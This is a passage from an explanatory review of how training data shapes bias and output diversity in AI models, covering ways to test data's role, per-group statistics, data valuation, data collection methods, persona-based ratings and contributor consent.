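The index is 1 if all options are equally common and 0 if the model always picks the same one. With four options and a split of 97/1/1/1, it is 0.12. On the English text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78, but Kimi scored only 0.18 on the Chinese versions. Chinese-speaking users of Kimi would therefore see much less variety than English-speaking ones. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so the scores may not apply to tools that use it.

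Less variety is sometimes an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates this effect from other losses of variety by also measuring variety among correct answers only. Correct answers accounted for 38% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. When no answer is strictly correct, the comparison also has to include quality. The later training of the Olmo 3 models removed 63% of the variety in their stories, yet an AI judge preferred the new stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

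### Finding out whether the data is responsible

None of these tests alone can show that training data caused a result. For example, Gupta and Brown compared images with the workforce, not with the pictures that Stable Diffusion learned from. The skew could have come from those pictures, their captions, or a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Since the LAION-5B training set was public, researchers could have counted the women in pictures captioned "scientist".

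Testing a model before and after a single stage of training can help narrow down the cause of unequal performance. Ryan and colleagues did this with transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. The models had to identify the secret word from the players' conversation. The base models were right about 5% to 8% of the time for all three groups. Supervised fine-tuning of one of them, Mistral, raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

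Everyone benefited, but Americans benefited most. The next stage, preference tuning, had much less effect. It significantly raised accuracy for American speakers in one model and had no significant effect in another. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that RLHF adds geographic bias, but most of the gap in this test appeared before preference tuning.

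The effect of fine-tuning is uncertain. A model that is right 8% of the time can't show a 17-point gap between dialects, so the base model may always have understood American speakers better, and fine-tuning may have exposed the difference by teaching it how to play.

In another before-and-after comparison, the final model was much like the earlier one. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measured how far replies adapt to a user's AAL. After preference tuning, models in all five families tested adapted almost not at all. Base models were available for four of these families, and only one of these base models adapted more than its tuned version under every prompt tried. Without the base models, it would have been easy to blame tuning for the lack of adaptation in all five families.

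Comparing two models that went through the same training stages with different data can help show how the data affects the result. The Olmo 3 models include a "Think" version, fine-tuned on examples written by two AI models, and an "Instruct" version, fine-tuned on examples from more sources. During supervised fine-tuning, the Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety and the Instruct version lost 38%. But the developers started the Instruct version from the fine-tuned Think version instead of the base model, so the data was not the only difference.

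The strongest evidence comes from changing only the data. Skobelev and colleagues trained their four models further on people's survey answers, and the typical collision ratio moved close to 1 for all of them. This shows that data can correct a lack of variety, but not what caused it. A developer could test a quality filter the same way, by training one small model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text. As with reward models, each version needs several runs to allow for chance.

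Researchers who can't afford to train models can count how often a subject appears in an open training set. For *n* documents that mention both the subject and the answer, a simple model of the chance *p* of a correct response is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* ln(1 + *n*).

If *b* were 0.5, going from 10 documents to 1,000 would multiply the odds by about 9.5, raising a 20% chance to 70%. A positive *b* shows only a correlation, since obscure facts may be both rarer and harder to learn. Document counts are therefore most convincing when the questions compared are similarly difficult.

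Much of the literature doesn't count training documents. Afolabi and colleagues use the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a proxy for its amount of training text, and accuracy mostly rises with that number. Nigerian Pidgin is the exception. It has the fewest articles of the four Nigerian languages but the highest scores, probably because it resembles English. The researchers suspect that Nigerian statistics are hard to learn because they are in tables in PDF reports. Common Crawl saves few PDFs, which would fit that explanation, but nobody has tested it.

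Even a direct count of words in the training data may not show why a model overuses them. Hamilton and Mimno found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's later training data contained any of the 11 words. "Elias" appeared 53 times per million words in those stories, compared with 2,428 in the stories the four models wrote. The words were more common in the data for preference tuning and reinforcement learning than in the fine-tuning data, so a small set of stories may have had a large effect. Confirming this would require retraining the model without those stories.

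These are the kinds of evidence behind some of the claims:

| Claim | Source | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models do badly on Africa and Asia because their training data covers those regions poorly | *ListQA* | Inferred from test scores |
| Accuracy is lower in languages with less text online | Afolabi and colleagues | Correlation with Wikipedia article counts |
| Non-English examples in fine-tuning improved other languages | Ryan and colleagues | Correlation across a few chatbots |
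| A small set of stories led to the lighthouses | Hamilton and Mimno | Word counts in the training data |
| Fine-tuning widened the gap between dialects | Ryan and colleagues | Test before and after one stage |
| Survey answers made a model's opinions as varied as people's | Skobelev and colleagues | Training experiment |

The first four rest only on correlation or inference, though they may well be right. For instance, Bengali made up only 71 of about 1.3 million examples in one of the fine-tuning sets, and the chatbot trained on that set got worse at answering questions in Bengali while improving in most other languages. But a developer can't tell from this evidence how much the results would change with different data.

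### Reporting results by group

An overall score can hide a large gap. Suppose a tool answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly. Group A has 900 of the questions and group B has 100:

| | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 900 | 828 | 92% | 90% to 94% |
| Group B | 100 | 72 | 72% | 63% to 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

A useful report would give the worst-group score (72%), its interval and the gap (20 points, with an interval of about 11 to 29). It could add that group B gets a wrong answer 3.5 times as often, 28% of the time instead of 8%. The intervals use the Wilson formula, except for the gap, where the standard error is

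√(0.92 × 0.08/900 + 0.72 × 0.28/100) = 0.046.

If the test has a different mix of people from the target population, the overall figure also needs post-stratification, which weights each group's result by its share of that population. If group B makes up 40% of the tool's users, overall accuracy falls to 84%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With 1,000 questions for group B, the interval around 72% would narrow to 69–75%, whereas more questions for group A would hardly help. Intervals can get very wide when there are few questions. For Velvet-14B's results in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, the interval is 58–60% for Europe (4,288 questions), 40–71% for Antarctica (35 questions), and 0–100% for the Arctic (two questions).

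These formulas assume that each question is independent evidence. In the Nigerian test, 81 of the 100 questions about Nigeria came from one survey report, so a model that had learned that report could answer most of them. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formulas give. A tester can address this by using questions from more sources, or by calculating the interval by repeatedly resampling whole reports instead of single questions.

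A developer who compares many groups will find a bad score by chance. If a tool is 80% accurate for each of 20 groups and is tested on 100 questions per group, the lowest score will typically be about 72%. The developer should retest the tool on the lowest-scoring group with new questions before spending money on new data for that group.

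## Filling the gaps by crowdsourcing, crawling or generating more data

Once a retest confirms that a tool works badly for some group, the developer has to decide what data to add. Repeating the group's existing text more often in training, or giving its raters more weight, takes little effort but adds no new data. To get new data, the developer can ask people to supply it, search the web more closely, or generate it with other AI models.

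### What a batch of data is worth

The value of a batch of data is how much it improves a model's score on a chosen test. In an invented example, a chatbot scores 60 out of 100 on questions from speakers of a small language and 90 on questions from everyone else. Adding a million English pages raises both scores by half a point. Adding a thousand documents by speakers of the small language raises the first score to 70 and leaves the second at 90. On the small group's test, each of those documents is worth as much as 20,000 English pages on average.

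On a test of all users, the order can reverse. If the small group makes up 2% of users, its documents raise the average score by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points, while the English pages raise it by 0.5. The documents raise the average more than the English pages only if the group makes up more than 5% of the test. Below that share, a developer who judges purchases by the average score will keep buying English text.

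Extra data can also make a tool worse. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that combining dissimilar sources of medical data sometimes lowered accuracy overall or for the worst-served group. More data generally helps, but if the people in a new source differ from those the tool serves, that difference can outweigh the gain.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of hospital data, tested the rule of choosing the source with the most records from the group that needs better results. The number of those records did not predict how much the group gained. At one hospital, adding data from any other source raised accuracy for white and Black patients but lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Neither study involved chatbots, but both give developers good reason to try a small batch first. As with a quality filter, they can train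 small models with and without the batch and compare the scores for every group.

### Estimating value without retraining

Retraining is affordable for five candidate batches but not for five million documents. Influence functions estimate how much the model's error on a test question would rise if one document had been missing from training. Up to a constant, the influence of document *z* on question *q* is

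**g**(*q*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ **g**(*z*).

Here **g**(*z*) lists how the error on the document changes when each of the model's internal numbers is adjusted slightly, and **g**(*q*) is the same list for the question. **H** describes the curvature of the error around the trained model. The influence is high when an adjustment that helps with the document also helps with the question.

For a language model, **H** is far too large to compute exactly, so practical methods approximate it. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods' predictions with the real effects in 400 retraining runs of GPT-2. A method that traces the whole training run had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Two methods that use less compute and need only the finished model had correlations of 0.26 and 0.18.

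Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the highest-scoring texts contain relevant material. They trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and kept the test items that only the models trained with those sentences got right. They then examined the ten most influential sentences for each item. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. Many of the others were indirectly relevant, but the researchers warn that a payment scheme based on such scores could still reward the wrong people.

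Adding up the scores of single documents also doesn't reliably predict the effect of a batch, which is a problem for anyone buying one. According to *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), the sum often diverges from the real effect as the number of documents grows.

The Shapley value, from game theory, can be applied to whole collections. Imagine that contributors add their data one at a time, in every possible order. A contributor's value is the average of

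*U*(*S* and the contributor) − *U*(*S*),

where *S* is the set of people who came earlier and *U* is the test score of a model trained on their data. Suppose two villages record similar stories. Either collection alone raises a score from 60 to 70, and both together raise it to 71. Removing one village's stories costs only 1 point, so a leave-one-out estimate makes each collection look nearly worthless. The Shapley value is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 for each village, and the two values add up to the full 11 points.

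Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a separate model for every combination of contributors, which means 1,024 models for ten contributors and more than a billion for 30. The values also depend on the test data. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports that adding random noise to the test examples of simple classifiers shrank the values of the training examples towards zero, although the training data had not changed.

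### Pictures of Southeast Asia

In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) tried all three methods for SEA-VL, a project that collects pictures of food, landmarks, traditions and daily life in the 11 countries of Southeast Asia.

For the crowdsourced part, people uploaded their own photos with captions in English and their native language, and at least two others checked each photo. This took 85 days and produced about 10,000 photos. Checkers found at least 89% of them culturally relevant, and the captions scored 2.94 out of 3.

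For the crawled images, the researchers searched two existing web collections, LAION and COYO, for pictures resembling a reference set of Southeast Asian images. They kept those whose average cosine similarity to the set was high enough. About 1.72 million of 1.28 billion pictures passed, and 1.27 million remained after they removed near-duplicates. Filtering took four days. About 85% of the pictures in a sample were relevant, and model-written captions scored 2.42. If the 85% holds for the whole collection, about 190,000 pictures are irrelevant and more than a million are relevant, over a hundred times as many as crowdsourcing produced.

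Four image generators did much worse when asked for pictures of people eating particular dishes, visiting heritage sites or taking part in traditions. Even the best generator scored below 1.5 out of 3 for correctness in every category, while real photographs scored close to 3. The project left the generated pictures out of its dataset, partly because of the generators' licences. The generators were open models from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better, but local people would still have to check the details.

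Crowdsourcing and crawling each introduced a new selection bias. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited through social media, mailing lists and their own contacts, and received far more photographs from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia. The crawl depended on reference pictures from two earlier datasets. According to the paper's comparison, neither dataset covers Myanmar, Brunei or Timor-Leste, so the filter could find pictures from those countries only if they resembled pictures from neighbouring countries. The model-written captions are only in English because the researchers found captions in local languages too poor to use.

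Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend filtered web images for large training sets and crowdsourced images for difficult tests. That seems right as long as the images are online. If nobody has posted pictures of a village festival, a developer needs someone to photograph it.

### Which contributors supply good data

Gao, Xiong and colleagues set up a Chinese platform to collect test questions for language models and studied its contributors (*Cognitive Bias and Reassignment*, 2025). The platform attracted over 10,000 people and 150,000 entries in six months. Contributors pick a task, write a question and see answers from three randomly chosen models. They then select the best answer or write a better one, and expert reviewers accept or reject the entry.

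The analysis covers 46,224 entries from 371 people who had each submitted at least 30. Women's entries passed review 55% of the time on average, and men's 45%. People in their thirties had the highest pass rates of any age group. The median pass rate was about 70% for people with only a high-school education and 45% for people with bachelor's degrees. Contributors from medicine and from art and design had medians of about 30%.

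These figures don't show that doctors' data is bad. Different groups chose different tasks, and this platform's reviewers decided what passed, using standards that may have suited some people better than others. The analysis covered frequent contributors, who may also differ from the thousands who submitted a few entries and left.

People often chose tasks their group did poorly on. Contributors with doctorates made up 82% of those who tried a task called "Weak Correlation Reasoning", but only 43% of their entries passed, compared with 51% across all their tasks. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. But they inferred confidence from participation, and people may also pick a task because it is interesting or pays well.

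To match people to tasks, the researchers trained a small language model on descriptions of the groups and tasks, along with past pass rates. It identified the better match 61.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% before this training, a relative gain of 35.78%. The paper's introduction wrongly presents this gain as a rise in contributors' pass rate. The expected reward per submission rose by 20.68% over the untrained model's assignments, not over the tasks people had chosen for themselves, and by about 11% over the best of the other methods tested. These results come from past records, and a live trial was still to come.

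Such a system costs little to run and might spare contributors much rejected work, but it also assigns tasks to people based on their group's average performance. If the platform stops offering medical questions to art students, it will never find the ones who write them well. It also loses questions that a patient would ask but a doctor would not. Recommending tasks while leaving every task open to everyone would avoid much of this problem.

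### Generated and translated text

Generated text has worked better than generated pictures, at least in languages where a small model starts out weak. *Kakugo* (2026) used a larger model to generate and translate training examples in 54 languages with little text online, then trained a small model on them. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.9% on a reading test and 8.8% on sorting texts by topic, but only 1.9% on exam questions. The small model improved a lot in Javanese and Yorùbá, but in Telugu and Bengali, which it already handled fairly well, the original version did better than the retrained one.

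A small batch can provide most of the benefit. *Less is More* (2026) adapted a search model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, to Armenian. With 10,000 roughly translated pairs of texts, the model's average score rose from 64.3 to 76.1. With a million pairs, the results were mostly within 1% of that. A developer who tests after the first 10,000 pairs could spend the money for the other 990,000 on text by native speakers instead.

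Translated text adds facts and vocabulary but keeps the outlook of the source text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a collection of machine-translated text in 36 languages, recommends using it alongside native text, not as a replacement. Many tests share the bias because their questions were also first written in English, so a model trained on translations can score well on them and still write stilted Norwegian. The gain from translated text is more convincing when measured on questions that native speakers wrote in their own language.

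Generated text may be worst in the languages that most need it. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) compared models as generators of training data in six languages and found that they worked better in languages with more pages in Common Crawl. Generating data could therefore widen the gap between large and small languages even while it improves results in both.

Generated text also tends to be typical, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, and more variety is lost each time a model trains on the previous one's output. If an idiom appears in one of every 500 sentences and a model reproduces it at that rate, there is a 14% chance that 1,000 generated sentences will not include it. A second model trained only on those sentences could not learn the idiom. In practice, the tendency towards typical text makes this more likely. Mixing in human text keeps the idiom available,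 but no ratio of human to generated text suits every case.

### Asking a model to rate as a member of a group

Models can also stand in for human raters, and they can label a million answers in the time it takes to recruit a panel. In persona prompting, also called sociodemographic prompting, a developer asks a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman with a college degree. This is tempting when raters from underrepresented groups are hard to find.

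*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested it with 23 open models and 43,402 ratings by 971 people of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. The paper compared the probabilities each model gave to the five points on the scale with each group's actual ratings, using the same kind of distance-based match that Elle used for reward models. Without a persona, all the models matched white and college-educated raters best.

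Personas helped nearly all the base models. Among models that had also been trained to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero, but it differed by group. Personas brought these models closer to the ratings of men, white people, and people with high-school or college education. They moved the models further from the ratings of women, Black and Asian people, and people with graduate degrees. The damage was greatest for offensiveness, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

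| Persona | How the group's real ratings differ from the average | How the persona changed the models' ratings | Change in match with the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |

A fall of 0.074 is like moving another 30% of the model's probability one step away from the group's ratings on the five-point scale. Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average person did, but the models rated them as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. The persona seems to have triggered a stereotype of who takes offence. Combining two traits made the result worse, with a change of −0.087 for Black women.

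Without personas, the models rated emails as less polite than people did. Most personas raised the ratings, which brought them closer to people's and made the personas seem to work. But whether a persona raised or lowered the ratings often had nothing to do with how the group itself rated the emails. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average, yet the Asian persona made the models rate them as more polite.

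The study covers three tasks in English and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models matched people better overall, but personas did not help them more than they helped smaller models. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, also found that personas often failed to improve labels of sexist tweets and sometimes made them worse. Persona prompting saves the cost of recruiting a group, but it can add a stereotype of the group to the data as if it were the group's own view.

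### Correcting machine ratings with human ones

A safer way to use machine ratings is to measure their error on a small human sample. Suppose a model rates 10,000 comments for offensiveness, with an average of 2.4 out of 5, and people over 50 rate 200 randomly chosen ones. If their ratings average 0.6 lower than the model's on the same comments, the corrected estimate for over-50s is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. In general, it is

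average of all machine ratings + average of (human rating − machine rating) in the sample.

This works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the sample is random. The model saves human effort only if its errors vary less from comment to comment than the ratings do. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error with 200 human ratings is about 1/√200 = 0.07.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested this correction with 200 human ratings for each task. They also tried a version that starts with a random sample, learns which groups the model misjudges, and then collects more ratings from those groups. To keep the estimate unbiased, it gives each rating a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. These are the average errors, in percentage points, with ratings from GPT-5.2:

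| Method | Politeness, over-50s | Politeness, all age groups | Offensiveness, over-50s | Offensiveness, all age groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona prompt, no correction | 12.9 | 7.0 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Correction with a random human sample | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correction with extra ratings from misjudged groups | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Either correction removed most of the error for offensiveness. Targeting helped over-50s a little in both tasks but made the average across age groups worse. It also cut the average number of ratings from Black people in the offensiveness task from 9.0 to 6.8 out of 200. Developers using this method should therefore set a minimum number of ratings for each group instead of relying on the predicted errors alone.

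The method corrects a group's average rating but doesn't correct the ratings of individual comments. It can show that older people find a chatbot ruder than the model's ratings suggest, but it doesn't produce the individual comparisons that a reward model needs.

Sometimes the machine ratings aren't worth using. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, replicated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic views than another's. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Tests using only 100 human labels found an effect that wasn't there in about 10% of cases, compared with 30–40% for tests that mixed human and machine labels without correction. Correction methods reduced these false alarms but increased the share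 of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. A developer who only wants to know whether two groups differ may do better to pay for a few hundred human ratings.

### Pay and consent

Most of these remedies rely on the people whom the data left out. Targeted sampling gives the most work to groups for which models are inaccurate. These groups are often already marginalised, and the work may consist of reading insults about them. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that raters should know this in advance and that their pay should reflect it. Detailed records of age, race and education can also make a rater identifiable, especially in a small community.

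SEA-VL offered co-authorship instead of money to anyone who earned 200 points, and gave more points for contributions from countries where it expected few participants. This recognises contributors, who often went uncredited in earlier projects. But co-authorship is worth much more to a graduate student than to a street vendor, so the offer may attract mostly people already close to research. The scheme did not cover the photographers whose pictures came from LAION and COYO.

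It is hard to pay people fairly according to the measured value of their data. Leave-one-out estimates would badly underpay the two villages with similar stories. Shapley values divide the credit better, but a new test could change everyone's pay even if their work stayed the same. A fee agreed in advance is easier to understand, and the developer can still use estimates of value to decide what to collect next.

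Consent also has to cover people other than the contributor. SEA-VL required contributors to upload only photographs they owned and to blur faces, number plates and house addresses. Blurring protects bystanders' identities, but a community may still not want pictures of a ceremony in a training set. The project released its dataset under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, copy and adapt it. Contributors need to know this before they upload, because deleting a picture from the original dataset does not remove it from copies or from models already trained on it.
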